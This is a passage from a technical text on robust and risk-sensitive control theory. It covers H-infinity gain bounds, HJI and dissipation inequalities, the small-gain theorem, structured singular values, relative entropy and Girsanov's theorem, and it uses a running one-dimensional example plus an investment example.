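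In the one-dimensional example, the robust control $u = -8x$ gives $\dot x = -7x + h$ and $|z|^2 = 8x^2 + u^2 = 72x^2$. The system amplifies a disturbance of frequency $\omega$ by $\sqrt{72/(49+\omega^2)}$. This factor is largest at frequency zero, so the gain is $\sqrt{72}/7 \approx 1.21$. The design used $\theta = 5/8$, so $\gamma = \sqrt{1.6} \approx 1.26$. The standard regulator $u = -4x$ has a gain of 1.63.

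George Zames proposed the gain as a design criterion at a conference in 1979. LQG control minimises an average cost for a disturbance whose spectrum the designer knows. In *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, Zames (1981) objected that in many practical problems the designer knows only that the disturbance belongs to some set. In audio design, for example, it may be any narrow-band signal between 20 and 20,000 hertz. He also noted that the gain of systems in series is easy to estimate, because it is at most the product of their separate gains. The quadratic norm of LQG theory lacks this property, which is a disadvantage when a signal passes through the system and then through an unknown error.

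### From the HJI inequality to a gain bound

Put the equilibrium at $x = 0$. Suppose that a smooth function $V \ge 0$ with $V(0) = 0$ and a control $u^*(x)$ satisfy

$$\ell(x,u^*) + V_x^\top\left[f(x,u^*) + \sigma h\right] - \tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}|h|^2 \le 0 \quad\text{for all } x \text{ and } h.$$

This is the relaxed HJI condition from the end of the previous section, for a $V$ that does not depend on time. It limits how fast $V$ can rise along the motion:

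$$\frac{dV}{dt} \;\le\; \tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}|h|^2 - \tfrac12|z|^2.$$

Control theorists call this a *dissipation inequality*, after Jan Willems's theory of dissipative systems. One can picture $V$ as stored energy: the disturbance supplies it, the output draws on it, and the store never rises faster than the difference. Integration gives the earlier cost bound, with $V(x(T))$ as the charge for the final state:

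$$\tfrac12\int_0^T|z|^2dt + V(x(T)) \;\le\; V(x(0)) + \tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}\int_0^T|h|^2dt.$$

If the system starts from rest, $V(x(0)) = 0$. Since $V(x(T)) \ge 0$, dropping it from the inequality shows that the gain is at most $\gamma$. This argument requires $V$ to be nonnegative. The root $p = -8/3$ in the earlier example also solves the HJI equation, but it leaves $V(x(T))$ with no lower bound, so the inequality no longer limits $z$.

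For nonlinear systems $\dot x = a(x) + b(x)u + \sigma(x)h$ with running cost $\tfrac12(|c(x)|^2 + |u|^2)$, the best control is $u = -b^\top V_x$. van der Schaft (1992), in *L2-Gain Analysis of Nonlinear Systems and Nonlinear State Feedback H∞ Control*, proved that this control keeps the gain at or below $\gamma$ whenever a smooth $V \ge 0$ with $V(0)=0$ satisfies

$$V_x^\top a + \tfrac12 V_x^\top\left(\theta\sigma\sigma^\top - bb^\top\right)V_x + \tfrac12|c|^2 \le 0.$$

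He also proved a partial converse. Suppose that some smooth feedback achieves the gain $\gamma$, and that disturbances can drive the controlled system from rest to any state. Then the *available storage* at $x$, which is the largest value of $\tfrac12\int(|z|^2 - \gamma^2|h|^2)\,dt$ that any disturbance can produce starting from $x$, is finite. If this function is also smooth, it satisfies the inequality above, and the feedback computed from it achieves $\gamma$. So when the available storage is smooth, the designer can search for $V$ instead of searching among all feedback laws and still find a feedback that achieves $\gamma$. Smoothness is easier to establish near the equilibrium.

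The function $V$ is not unique. For $\dot x = -7x + h$, every $\tfrac12px^2$ with $p$ between 8 and 14.4 satisfies the dissipation inequality. Setting $p = 8$ gives the available storage $4x^2$, which is also the value of the game. Setting $p = 14.4$ gives $7.2x^2$, the least net supply for a disturbance to bring the state from rest to $x$.

### The small-gain argument

Now let the model error generate the disturbance. Represent it as a block $\Delta$ that receives $z$ and returns $h$, and assume that its gain is at most $\delta$, so that $\int_0^T|h|^2dt \le \delta^2\int_0^T|z|^2dt$. Putting this into the integrated dissipation inequality gives

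$$\int_0^T|z|^2dt \;\le\; 2V(x(0)) + \gamma^2\delta^2\int_0^T|z|^2dt,$$

and if $\gamma\delta < 1$,

$$\int_0^T|z|^2dt \;\le\; \frac{2V(x(0))}{1-\gamma^2\delta^2}.$$

The right side does not depend on $T$, so the cost stays finite however long the system runs. In the standard linear-quadratic problem, under the usual detectability condition, a finite cost also means that the state returns to zero. No error with gain below $1/\gamma$ can therefore destabilise the loop. Zames gives the argument as a series. Each trip round the loop multiplies a signal's size by at most $\gamma\delta$, which is less than 1, so the sum of the signals over all trips converges.

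In the one-dimensional example, the error $h = kx$ has gain $|k|/\sqrt{72}$. Starting from $x(0)=1$, the cost is at most $4/(1-k^2/45)$. At $k=5$ this bound is 9, which equals the actual cost. The guarantee holds for $|k|$ below 6.7, and the loop becomes unstable at $k=7$. Unlike the earlier bound, this one can be computed from a limit on $k$ without knowing the trajectory.

The condition is also necessary if $\Delta$ may be any stable linear system within the bound. If $G$ amplifies some sinusoid by $1/\delta$, a block of gain $\delta$ can return it to the input of $G$ with its original amplitude and phase, so the oscillation never dies out. *Converse Theorems for Integral Quadratic Constraints* (2019) contains a version in which the bound varies with frequency. The loop is stable for every stable linear $\Delta$ with $\|\Delta(j\omega)\| \le w(\omega)$ if and only if $\|G(j\omega)\| < 1/w(\omega)$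 at every frequency.

The frequency weight $w$ makes a large difference for neglected dynamics. Suppose the actuator follows the command $u$ with a lag $\tau$, so that the delivered input $v$ obeys $\tau\dot v = u - v$. The model error is $h = v - u$. Its size relative to $u$ is $\omega\tau/\sqrt{1+\omega^2\tau^2}$, which is close to zero for slow commands and approaches 1 for fast ones. With $u = -8x$, the gain from $h$ to $u$ is $8/\sqrt{49+\omega^2}$, with a peak of $8/7$. A single bound for all frequencies would have to be 1, and since $8/7$ exceeds 1, the test would fail for any lag. The weighted test multiplies the two factors at each frequency, and their product never exceeds $8\tau/(1+7\tau)$, which is below 1 whenever $\tau < 1$. The weighted test is exact in this example, because the loop is stable precisely when $\tau < 1$.

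### A constraint on signals instead of a model of the error

The small-gain proof used only one fact about $\Delta$, an inequality between the energies of $h$ and $z$. For a stable linear block, Parseval's theorem makes this inequality over an infinite horizon equivalent to the frequency bound $\|\Delta(j\omega)\|\le\delta$. The inequality then also holds up to any finite time $T$, because $h$ cannot depend on future values of $z$, so setting $z$ to zero after $T$ does not change $h$ before $T$.

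Engineers call such an inequality an *integral quadratic constraint*. Petersen stresses that it restricts the signals, not the block, so it applies to both time-varying parameters and nonlinear functions. Adding a constant $d$ to its right side allows for outside noise of limited energy, or for energy initially stored in the neglected dynamics. The bound on $\int|z|^2dt$ then becomes $(2V(x(0)) + \gamma^2d)/(1-\gamma^2\delta^2)$, and the stability condition is unchanged.

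Some of the errors from the first section look like this as blocks:

| Model error | Disturbance $h$ | Gain of the block |
|---|---|---|
| Actuator ten per cent too strong | $0.1u$ | 0.1, from $u$ |
| Neglected actuator lag | $v - u$ | rises with frequency towards 1, from $u$ |
| Coefficient drifting by up to $k$ | $k(t)x$, with $\lvert k(t)\rvert\le k$ | at most $k$, from $x$ |
| $\sin\varphi$ replaced by $\varphi$, up to one radian | $\sin\varphi-\varphi$ | 0.16, from $\varphi$ |

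The pendulum entry holds only while the angle $\varphi$ stays below one radian, which the designer has to check separately. With a uniform gain bound, covering nonlinear and time-varying errors requires no stricter condition than covering linear ones, because $\gamma\delta<1$, where $\gamma$ is the actual gain, is sufficient for all of them and necessary even for the linear ones.

The choice of $z$ limits which model errors the guarantee covers. If $Q$ gives a state variable no weight, that variable does not appear in $z$, and an error that depends on it may produce a large $h$ while $z$ is small. $Q$ and $R$ therefore express the designer's preferences and also determine which model errors count as small. Noise that never dies out, such as white noise, has infinite energy and needs a probabilistic description instead.

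A more general constraint replaces $\delta^2|z|^2 - |h|^2$ with another quadratic form in $z$ and $h$, whose coefficients, the *multiplier*, may depend on frequency. A multiplier can encode more than a bound on size, such as the fact that a component only absorbs energy. *Stability analysis by dynamic dissipation inequalities* (2018) traces this framework to Vladimir Yakubovich and Zames. The loop is stable if its linear part satisfies a matching inequality at every frequency, and the Kalman-Yakubovich-Popov lemma turns these infinitely many conditions into one matrix inequality that a computer can check.

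### Computing the controller

Zames's formulation did not come with a practical way of computing controllers. A general procedure existed by 1984, but it required several Riccati equations of increasing size and produced complicated controllers with many states. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, reduced the work to two Riccati equations, one for control and one for estimation, and obtained a controller with no more states than the model. When the controller can measure the whole state, only the control equation remains. For the standard linear-quadratic problem it is

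$$0 = Q + A^\top P + PA - P\left(BR^{-1}B^\top - \theta DD^\top\right)P,$$

which is the stationary HJI equation with $V = \tfrac12x^\top Px$. The matrix in brackets may have eigenvalues of both signs, so a suitable $P$ need not exist. It exists exactly when some stabilising controller achieves a gain below $\gamma$.

Doyle and colleagues also describe how to compute the H-infinity norm without scanning the frequencies. For a stable system $\dot x = Fx + Dh$ with output $z = Cx$, the norm is below $\gamma$ exactly when the matrix

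$$\begin{pmatrix} F & \gamma^{-2}DD^\top \\ -C^\top C & -F^\top\end{pmatrix}$$

has no eigenvalues on the imaginary axis. One picks a $\gamma$, computes the eigenvalues, and adjusts $\gamma$ up or down. In the one-dimensional example the eigenvalues are $\pm\sqrt{49 - 72/\gamma^2}$, and they stay off the axis exactly when $\gamma > \sqrt{72}/7$, the gain found earlier.

Doyle and colleagues recognised that their Riccati equations were those of linear-quadratic differential games. Tamer Başar and Pierre Bernhard's 1991 book *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems* derived the controllers directly from game theory, which let them treat finite horizons and delayed or sampled measurements in the same way. Van der Schaft's 1992 theorem replaced the Riccati equation with the HJI inequality for nonlinear systems. He remarked that "nonlinear H-infinity control" is strictly a misnomer,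 because the H-infinity norm is defined for frequency responses, and that the accurate term would refer to the gain.

### Errors that cannot occur

The main objection to a gain bound is that it admits far too many errors. Kwakernaak illustrates this with a model with only one uncertain parameter. If the parameter has a strong effect, the designer must choose a large bound, which also admits entirely different errors, including ones that change the number of state variables. The test may then fail even though no possible value of the parameter destabilises the loop. He considers the bound best suited to neglected fast dynamics, which can take almost any form within it.

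The small-gain test can be very pessimistic, as a weakly damped spring shows. Let $\ddot x + 0.02\,\dot x + (1+k)x = 0$, where the constant $k$ is an error in the stiffness. The motion is stable for every $k > -1$. Treated as a disturbance, the error is $h = -kx$, and the gain from $h$ to $x$ is 50 near the natural frequency, so the test guarantees stability only for $|k| < 0.02$. The bound is this tight because a general dynamic error with gain 0.02 could delay the signal by a quarter of a cycle and cancel the damping, which a constant stiffness error cannot do. The test is much less pessimistic if the stiffness can change over time, because a variation of slightly more than 4 per cent at twice the natural frequency is enough to make the oscillation grow.

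Petersen describes the underlying compromise: designers often enlarge the class of errors on purpose, because the larger class leads to a problem they can solve, and pay for it with an overcautious controller. *Structured uncertainty* is an attempt to enlarge it less. The designer lists the separate sources of error, gives each its own block, and requires $\Delta$ to be block-diagonal, so that each error receives only its own part of $z$. In 1982 Doyle introduced a replacement for the norm that respects this structure, the *structured singular value*

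$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\,\|\Delta\| : \det(I - M\Delta) = 0\,\}},$$

where the minimum runs only over blocks of the permitted form, and $\mu = 0$ if none of them makes the determinant zero. With $M = G(j\omega)$, a zero determinant means that the loop can sustain an oscillation at frequency $\omega$. The loop tolerates all permitted errors of size up to $\delta$ if $\mu(G(j\omega)) < 1/\delta$ at every frequency. If $\Delta$ may be any complex matrix, $\mu$ is just the norm. For the spring, only real numbers are permitted, and the determinant can vanish only at frequency zero with $k=-1$. The peak of $\mu$ is therefore 1 instead of 50.

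Separating two errors can help as much as knowing that a parameter is real. Suppose that at some frequency $z_1 = 10h_2$ and $z_2 = 0.1h_1$. The norm is 10, because an error of size 0.1 that feeds $z_1$ into $h_2$ closes a loop with gain 1. If the errors are separate, so that $h_1 = \delta_1z_1$ and $h_2 = \delta_2z_2$, a signal must pass through both to return, and the loop gain is $\delta_1\delta_2$. This product reaches 1 only if at least one error has size 1 or more, so $\mu = 1$.

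Braatz, Young and colleagues (1994), in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation*, proved that deciding whether $\mu$ exceeds a given number is NP-hard when some or all of the errors are real parameters. They showed that a fast algorithm for $\mu$ could also maximise any quadratic function over a box, with the uncertain parameters as the variables. So unless P = NP, no algorithm can compute $\mu$ exactly in polynomial time. The problem stays NP-hard when a block for neglected dynamics is added, as almost every realistic model requires. Fu, in *Approximation of Complex µ*, reports that it is also NP-hard when all blocks are complex, and that for purely real parameters even approximating $\mu$ to within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

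These are worst-case results, and in practice engineers compute an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound comes from a change of units. In the example with two errors, measuring $z_1$ and $h_1$ in units ten times larger leaves $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ unchanged but lowers the norm from 10 to 1. The smallest norm that such scaling can achieve is never below $\mu$, and Fu cites simulations with complex blocks in which it was within 20 per cent of $\mu$. Engineers get a lower bound by finding an actual error that destabilises the loop. ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, compared eight algorithms for the lower bound on 36 test problems in its *smart bench* and concluded that the best ones are both fast and very accurate. Weakly damped systems have extremely narrow peaks in $\mu$, so an upper bound computed only at selected frequencies can miss the peak and overstate the safety margin.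 Some newer methods avoid this by proving that a bound holds over a whole interval of frequencies.

A scaling that does not depend on frequency only changes the weights in $z$ and the columns of $D$, so the same HJI equation gives the controller. Designers commonly alternate between computing a controller for a fixed scaling and improving the scaling for that controller. Neither step makes the bound worse, but the alternation can stop before it reaches the best controller.

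## Risk-sensitive control and relative entropy: the same equation from probability

A gain bound gives no useful guarantee against white noise, because white noise has infinite energy. The designer can instead keep the noise in the model, drop the imagined opponent, and change how each run's cost enters the average.

### An exponential cost

Let $L = \int_0^T \ell\,dt + g(x(T))$ be the total cost of one run. It is random because the noise is. The standard problem minimises its mean, while *risk-sensitive control* minimises

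$$\frac1\theta \log E\,e^{\theta L}, \qquad \theta > 0.$$

The exponential gives high-cost runs far more weight than low-cost ones, and the logarithm and the factor $1/\theta$ convert the result back into units of cost. If $L$ is constant, the criterion equals that constant. Fleming therefore calls the criterion a certainty-equivalent expectation. It is the fixed cost that the designer would accept in exchange for the random one.

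For small $\theta$, expand the exponential to second order and then the logarithm:

$$\frac1\theta \log E\,e^{\theta L} = E\,L + \frac\theta2 \operatorname{Var} L + O(\theta^2).$$

A positive $\theta$ penalizes the variability of the cost as well as its average, while a negative $\theta$ rewards variability. In *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization*, Kataoka, Teranishi and Fujisaki (2026) mention exploring unknown environments as a task where such risk-seeking may be useful.

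The expansion is exact if $L$ is Gaussian, but it can be very inaccurate when the danger is rare and large. Suppose an accident costs 10 and happens with probability 1%, and there is no cost otherwise. The mean cost is 0.1 and the variance is 0.99.

| $\theta$ | Exponential criterion | Mean plus $\tfrac\theta2$ times variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.81 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 5.40 | 0.60 |

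At $\theta = 0.5$ the designer would give up 1.81 to be rid of an accident with an expected cost of 0.1.

### The logarithmic transform

Let the system be $dx = f(x,u)\,dt + \sigma(x,u)\,dw$, and let $\varphi(x,t)$ be the smallest achievable expectation of $\exp(\theta \times \text{remaining cost})$. Costs add up over time, so their exponentials multiply, and dynamic programming gives

$$\varphi(x,t) = \min_u E\left[e^{\theta\ell\,dt}\,\varphi(x+dx,\,t+dt)\right].$$

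Expanding to first order in $dt$, with the second-order term that the noise contributes, yields

$$-\varphi_t = \min_u\left\{\theta\ell\,\varphi + \varphi_x^\top f + \tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(\sigma\sigma^\top\varphi_{xx})\right\}.$$

To return to units of cost, set $V = \tfrac1\theta\log\varphi$, or $\varphi = e^{\theta V}$. Then $\varphi_t = \theta V_t\varphi$ and $\varphi_x = \theta V_x\varphi$, but the second derivative has two parts:

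$$\varphi_{xx} = \left(\theta V_{xx} + \theta^2 V_xV_x^\top\right)\varphi.$$

Substitute these and divide by the positive number $\theta\varphi$:

$$-V_t = \min_u\left\{\ell + V_x^\top f + \tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(\sigma\sigma^\top V_{xx}) + \tfrac\theta2\,|\sigma^\top V_x|^2\right\}.$$

The last term is the same as the opponent's term in the HJI equation, but here it comes from the curvature of the exponential and requires no opponent.

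Over a time $dt$, the noise changes the remaining cost by $V_x^\top\sigma\,dw$, a random amount with variance $|\sigma^\top V_x|^2dt$. The term is $\theta/2$ times that variance. The mean-variance approximation, which fails for the accident, is exact over an instant because Brownian increments are small and Gaussian. A cautious designer avoids states where $V$ is steep, since noise changes the future cost most there.

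In the standard linear-quadratic problem, substitute $V = \tfrac12x^\top Px + c(t)$. The trace affects only $c$, as it did without risk sensitivity, and $P$ satisfies the Riccati equation of the game. The noise now does influence the control law. For $dx = (x+u)\,dt + s\,dw$ with running cost $\tfrac12(8x^2+u^2)$ and $\theta = 5/8$, the long-run equation is

$$0 = 8 + 2p - (1-\theta s^2)\,p^2.$$

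With $s=1$ the solution is $p=8$, the gain the designer used against the opponent. Halving the noise lowers the gain to 4.5, and without noise it is 4, the gain of the standard regulator. A designer who uses this criterion does act more strongly when there is more noise.

Jacobson (1973), in *Optimal stochastic linear systems with exponential performance criteria*, found this dependence and concluded that certainty equivalence fails. He also showed that the exponential criterion leads to the same controllers as two deterministic quadratic differential games. The second player opposes the designer when $\theta>0$ and cooperates when $\theta<0$. For negative $\theta$ the extra term is the minimum over $h$ of $V_x^\top\sigma h + |h|^2/(2|\theta|)$, so the disturbance $h$ helps the designer, subject to a quadratic penalty on its size. With $\theta = -5/8$ and $s=1$, the gain falls to 2.9, because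 this designer expects the noise to help.

### A maximum over models

Jacobson's result matches the solutions of two problems without making it obvious why they should agree. The reason lies in a general formula about averages. It needs a measure of how far one probability model $\nu$ is from another, $\mu$. Their *relative entropy* is the expected log-likelihood ratio,

$$R(\nu\|\mu) = E^\nu \log\frac{d\nu}{d\mu},$$

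where $E^\nu$ is the average under $\nu$. It tells how much evidence against $\mu$ one run of data supplies on average if $\nu$ is the true model. It is infinite if $\nu$ gives positive probability to something that $\mu$ considers impossible.

The *variational formula* is

$$\frac1\theta\log E^\mu e^{\theta L} = \max_\nu\left\{E^\nu L - \frac1\theta R(\nu\|\mu)\right\}.$$

On the left, the designer trusts the model $\mu$ and averages an exponential under it. On the right, an opponent replaces $\mu$ with any model it chooses. The designer then incurs the average cost under that model, and the opponent incurs a penalty of $1/\theta = \gamma^2$ per unit of relative entropy. *Risk-Sensitive Investment Management via Free Energy–Entropy Duality* (Lleo and Runggaldier, 2026) takes its name for this relation from physics, where the logarithm on the left is called a free energy.

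Petersen gives a proof of a few lines. Define the *tilted model* $\nu^*$ by

$$\frac{d\nu^*}{d\mu} = \frac{e^{\theta L}}{E^\mu e^{\theta L}}.$$

For any other model $\nu$,

$$\log\frac{d\nu}{d\mu} = \log\frac{d\nu}{d\nu^*} + \theta L - \log E^\mu e^{\theta L}.$$

Take averages under $\nu$, divide by $\theta$ and rearrange:

$$E^\nu L - \frac1\theta R(\nu\|\mu) = \frac1\theta\log E^\mu e^{\theta L} - \frac1\theta R(\nu\|\nu^*).$$

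Relative entropy is never negative. This follows from averaging the inequality $s\log s \ge s-1$ under $\nu^*$, with $s = d\nu/d\nu^*$, because the right side averages to zero. Equality holds only when $s=1$, so the maximum is at $\nu=\nu^*$. The quantity being maximized is a fixed amount minus a distance from the worst choice, as in the completed square in the game.

Petersen assumes a bounded cost, but quadratic costs are unbounded. To handle them, one can cap the cost, apply the formula, and let the cap rise. If the exponential average is infinite, as it is in linear-quadratic problems when $\theta$ is too large, the opponent can also make the right side arbitrarily large.

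The tilted model multiplies the probability of each outcome by a factor that grows exponentially with its cost. In the accident example, the probability of an accident rises from 1 per cent to 2.7 per cent at $\theta=0.1$, 60 per cent at $\theta=0.5$ and 99.6 per cent at $\theta=1$. At $\theta=0.5$ the expected cost under the tilted model is 6.00, the opponent's penalty for the distortion is 4.19, and the difference is the 1.81 in the table.

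Because the right side is a maximum, the formula also bounds the expected cost under every model:

$$E^\nu L \;\le\; \frac1\theta\log E^\mu e^{\theta L} + \frac1\theta R(\nu\|\mu).$$

This extends the earlier cost bound to random disturbances, with relative entropy in place of energy. The designer gets the lowest such bound for the chosen $\theta$ by minimising the exponential criterion.

For negative $\theta$ the maximum becomes a minimum. Kataoka and colleagues treat both signs together using the Rényi divergence, a family of measures of distance between models in which relative entropy is the case of order 1. They assume that control and noise act through the same channels and that control is penalised less in directions where the noise is stronger. Minimising the exponential criterion then amounts to choosing a controller whose distribution of paths is as close as possible to a reference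 distribution that favours paths with low penalties. The controller is cautious for orders above 1 and risk-seeking for orders below 1.

### What a change of model does to a diffusion

The variational formula allows the opponent any model at all, but for a system driven by Brownian motion there is little to choose from. Under the nominal model, the increment $dw$ over a time $dt$ has mean zero and variance $dt$ in each component. Suppose its mean is really $h\,dt$. The relative entropy between two Gaussians with the same covariance is half the squared distance between their means, measured in standard deviations, which here is

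$$\frac{|h\,dt|^2}{2\,dt} = \tfrac12|h|^2dt.$$

*Girsanov's theorem* makes the sum of these steps precise, even when $h$ depends on the past. The alternative model has the likelihood ratio

$$\frac{d\nu}{d\mu} = \exp\left(\int_0^T h^\top dw - \tfrac12\int_0^T|h|^2dt\right),$$

and under it $dw = h\,dt + dw^h$, where $w^h$ is a new Brownian motion. The system becomes

$$dx = \left[f(x,u) + \sigma(x,u)h\right]dt + \sigma(x,u)\,dw^h.$$

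Substituting $dw = h\,dt + dw^h$ into the exponent turns its $-\tfrac12$ into $+\tfrac12$. The remaining stochastic integral averages to zero, so

$$R(\nu\|\mu) = \tfrac12E^\nu\int_0^T|h|^2dt.$$

The opponent's objective in the variational formula is therefore

$$E^\nu\left[\int_0^T\left(\ell - \tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}|h|^2\right)dt + g(x(T))\right],$$

the payoff of the differential game with noise added. In the game, the quadratic penalty on disturbance was a modelling choice. Here it is the relative entropy of the opponent's model, at the price $\gamma^2$.

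Girsanov's theorem requires the likelihood ratio to average one under the nominal model, since otherwise $\nu$ is not a probability distribution. Kataoka and colleagues guarantee this with a version of *Novikov's condition*, which requires exponentials of $\int|h|^2dt$ to have finite means. In *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (working paper 2004, journal article 2006), Hansen, Sargent and colleagues instead check that the distorted equation has a solution along which $\int|h|^2dt$ is finite, which avoids the extra assumptions about exponential moments.

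They also use the converse of the theorem. Every model with finite relative entropy comes from some $h$ in this way, so the opponent can change the drift of the system but not its volatility. A calculation shows why. Suppose the variance of the noise is really $r$ times its nominal value. Each observed increment then contributes a relative entropy of

$$\tfrac12\,(r - 1 - \log r),$$

whatever the time between observations. For $r = 1.1$ this is 0.0023. A thousand observations supply 2.3 units of evidence and a million supply 2,300, even if all of them fall within the same second. In continuous time the relative entropy is infinite, because the squared increments of a path reveal its volatility at once. By contrast, a constant shift $h$ of the drift supplies $\tfrac12|h|^2T$ in total however often one looks, and only waiting longer helps.

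The same reasoning rules out any change in a direction that the noise does not reach. If the nominal model has no noise in one component of the state, a short stretch of data would reveal an altered drift there. Within the directions that $\sigma$ covers, the class of errors is very large, because $h$ may depend on the whole past. Hansen and colleagues note that the class includes shocks that are correlated over time where the nominal model has independent ones, and shocks that affect the state with a different delay.

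In discrete time the opponent can increase the variance of the shock as well as shift its mean. If the remaining cost after a shock of variance 1 is $\tfrac12px^2$, the tilted shock has variance $1/(1-\theta p)$. For a shock of variance $dt$, the variance is multiplied by $1/(1-\theta p\,dt)$, which approaches 1 as the steps shrink. *Policy Optimization for H_2 Linear Control with H_∞ Robustness Guarantee* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2019) derives the long-run criterion for discrete-time linear systems. For a running cost without the factor one half, it is $-\tfrac1\theta\log\det(I-\theta PW)$, where $W$ is the covariance of the noise. This exceeds the trace of $PW$, but the two agree to first order when $W$ is small.

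It remains to find the drift of the tilted model. As time passes, its likelihood ratio relative to the nominal model is

$$M_t = \exp\left(\theta\int_0^t\ell\,ds + \theta V(x(t),t) - \theta V(x(0),0)\right).$$

At the final time $V=g$, and this is $e^{\theta L}$ divided by its mean. Itô's rule, the chain rule for diffusions, gives $dM = M\,\theta V_x^\top\sigma\,dw$; the terms in $dt$ cancel because $V$ satisfies the risk-sensitive equation and $u$ is optimal. A likelihood ratio with $dM = M\,h^\top dw$ belongs to the drift distortion $h$, so

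$$h^* = \theta\,\sigma^\top V_x,$$

which is the formula for the worst disturbance in the game.

In the one-dimensional example with $s=1$ and $u=-8x$, the state follows $dx = -7x\,dt + dw$ under the nominal model. Its long-run variance is $1/14$ and the mean cost is 2.57 per unit of time. The worst disturbance is $5x$, so under the tilted model $dx = -2x\,dt + dw^h$. The variance rises to $1/4$ and the mean cost to 9. Relative entropy accumulates at a rate of 3.125, which gives the opponent a penalty of 5 per unit of time. Subtracting this penalty from the mean cost leaves 4, the long-run value of the exponential criterion.

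### One control law from three problems

Hansen and colleagues approach the subject as economists. Their decision maker maximises discounted utility, and the parameter they call $\theta$ is the reciprocal of the one here. Stated for costs, they show that these problems lead to the same decisions:

- **The risk-sensitive problem.** The designer trusts the nominal model and minimises an exponential criterion.
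- **The penalty game.** The designer minimises expected cost while an opponent distorts the drift and pays for the relative entropy.
- **The distorted-model problem.** The designer minimises expected cost under one fixed model, whose drift already contains the worst-case distortion.

The risk-sensitive problem and the penalty game lead to the same differential equation, but solving the ordinary problem under the distorted model can give a different control. In the example, adding the worst disturbance $5x$ to the dynamics gives $dx = (6x+u)\,dt + dw$. The Riccati equation is then $0 = 8 + 12p - p^2$, which gives the control $u = -12.6x$ instead of $-8x$. The control is stronger because a designer using this model believes that keeping $x$ small also keeps the disturbance small. In the game, that benefit is partly offset because a smaller disturbance also reduces the opponent's penalty.

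Hansen and colleagues solve the difficulty by letting the disturbance depend on a second state $X$ that the designer cannot influence. It starts at the same value as $x$ and moves as $x$ would in the equilibrium of the game, so in the example

$$dX = -2X\,dt + dw^h, \qquad dx = (x + u + 5X)\,dt + dw^h.$$

The optimal control for this ordinary problem is $u = -4x - 4X$. The term $-4x$ is the standard regulator, and $-4X$ accounts for the future disturbance. Since $x$ and $X$ start at the same value and receive the same noise, they stay equal under this control, and the designer's action is always $-8x$.

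The robust control law is therefore also the best response to one particular belief about the world. This Bayesian interpretation requires exchanging the minimum and the maximum, which Isaacs' condition permits. Under the same condition, the outcome is the same whether both players commit to all their actions at the start or choose afresh at every instant.

If the designer discounts future costs by a factor $e^{-\delta t}$ and takes the exponential of the discounted total, the effective risk sensitivity at time $t$ is $\theta e^{-\delta t}$, so the designer becomes less cautious over time. To keep risk sensitivity constant, Hansen and colleagues apply the adjustment $\tfrac\theta2|\sigma^\top V_x|^2$ at every instant to the value of the remaining costs. In the equivalent game, this means discounting the relative entropy as well. Without discounting, a permanent error in the drift has infinite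 relative entropy, which means that enough data would eventually reveal it. Its discounted relative entropy is finite, so the decision maker continues to guard against it. Hansen and colleagues also consider an opponent with a fixed budget of relative entropy, which gives the same decisions when $\theta$ is chosen to match the budget.

### Dislike of risk or distrust of the model

If the three problems lead to identical decisions, nobody can tell from the decisions which problem someone is solving. Investment, which Lleo and Runggaldier study, is a simple example. The *Kelly strategy* maximises the average growth rate of wealth. Suppose that one asset has an expected return $a$ above the interest rate and volatility $s$. An investor who keeps a fraction $\pi$ of wealth in it achieves an average growth rate of $\pi a - \tfrac12\pi^2s^2$ above the interest rate, which is greatest at $\pi =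 a/s^2$.

A risk-sensitive investor applies the exponential criterion to the logarithm of wealth. In the equivalent game, the opponent shifts the mean of the noise by $h$ and pays $h^2/(2\theta)$, so the investor receives

$$\pi(a + sh) - \tfrac12\pi^2s^2 + \frac{h^2}{2\theta}.$$

The opponent minimises this with $h = -\theta s\pi$. The investor's best fraction is then

$$\pi = \frac{a}{(1+\theta)s^2},$$

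a *fractional Kelly* strategy. Under the worst-case model, the asset's expected return above the interest rate is only $a/(1+\theta)$.

If an asset has an expected return of 4 per cent above the interest rate and a volatility of 20 per cent, the Kelly strategy puts all wealth into it, and an investor with $\theta=1$ puts in half. Someone who accepts the 4 per cent but dislikes fluctuations will hold the half-invested portfolio. So will someone who is indifferent to fluctuations but suspects that the 4 per cent is wrong, and so will a plain Kelly investor who has estimated 2 per cent.

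Other evidence could separate distrust of the model from dislike of risk. A fair coin has known odds, so an investor who only distrusts the model has no reason to refuse a bet on it, but a risk-averse investor does. More data about the asset should make the distrustful investor bolder if the estimate of 4 per cent holds up, and leave the risk-averse one as cautious as before. Both tests put the investor in a second situation, where the two motives would lead to different values of $\theta$.

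When an engineer is free to set $\theta$, the interpretation determines how to choose it and how to judge the result. In the one-dimensional example with unit noise, moving from $u=-4x$ to $u=-8x$ raises the mean cost under the nominal model by 29 per cent, as before, but lowers the variance of the accumulated cost from 2.67 to 1.89 per unit of time. An engineer who trusts the model and dislikes variability should weigh these two changes against each other. One who distrusts the model should give them less weight than the costs in the earlier table of model errors.

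### When the noise vanishes

The risk-sensitive equation contains the term $\tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(\sigma\sigma^\top V_{xx})$, and the HJI equation of the deterministic game does not. In the linear-quadratic problem, this term changes only a constant in the value function. For a nonlinear system, it generally changes the control. The exact counterpart of the risk-sensitive problem is a game with noise.

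Fleming recovers the deterministic game as a limit. Let the noise enter as $\varepsilon\sigma\,dw$ and raise the risk sensitivity to $\theta/\varepsilon^2$. The logarithmic transform then gives

$$-V_t = \min_u\left\{\ell + V_x^\top f + \tfrac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(\sigma\sigma^\top V_{xx}) + \tfrac\theta2|\sigma^\top V_x|^2\right\}.$$

As $\varepsilon$ goes to zero, the trace term disappears and the HJI equation remains. Under the boundedness assumptions of his uniqueness result, Fleming uses viscosity solutions to show that $V$ converges to the upper value of the game, uniformly on every bounded region.

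The theory of large deviations, which estimates the probabilities of very rare events, explains why a maximum appears. The probability that weak noise imitates a given disturbance $h$ is roughly

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\varepsilon^2}\int_0^T|h|^2dt\right).$$

If it does, the exponential cost is $\exp(\theta L(h)/\varepsilon^2)$, where $L(h)$ is the cost of a run with that disturbance. The contribution of $h$ to the average is the product of the two,

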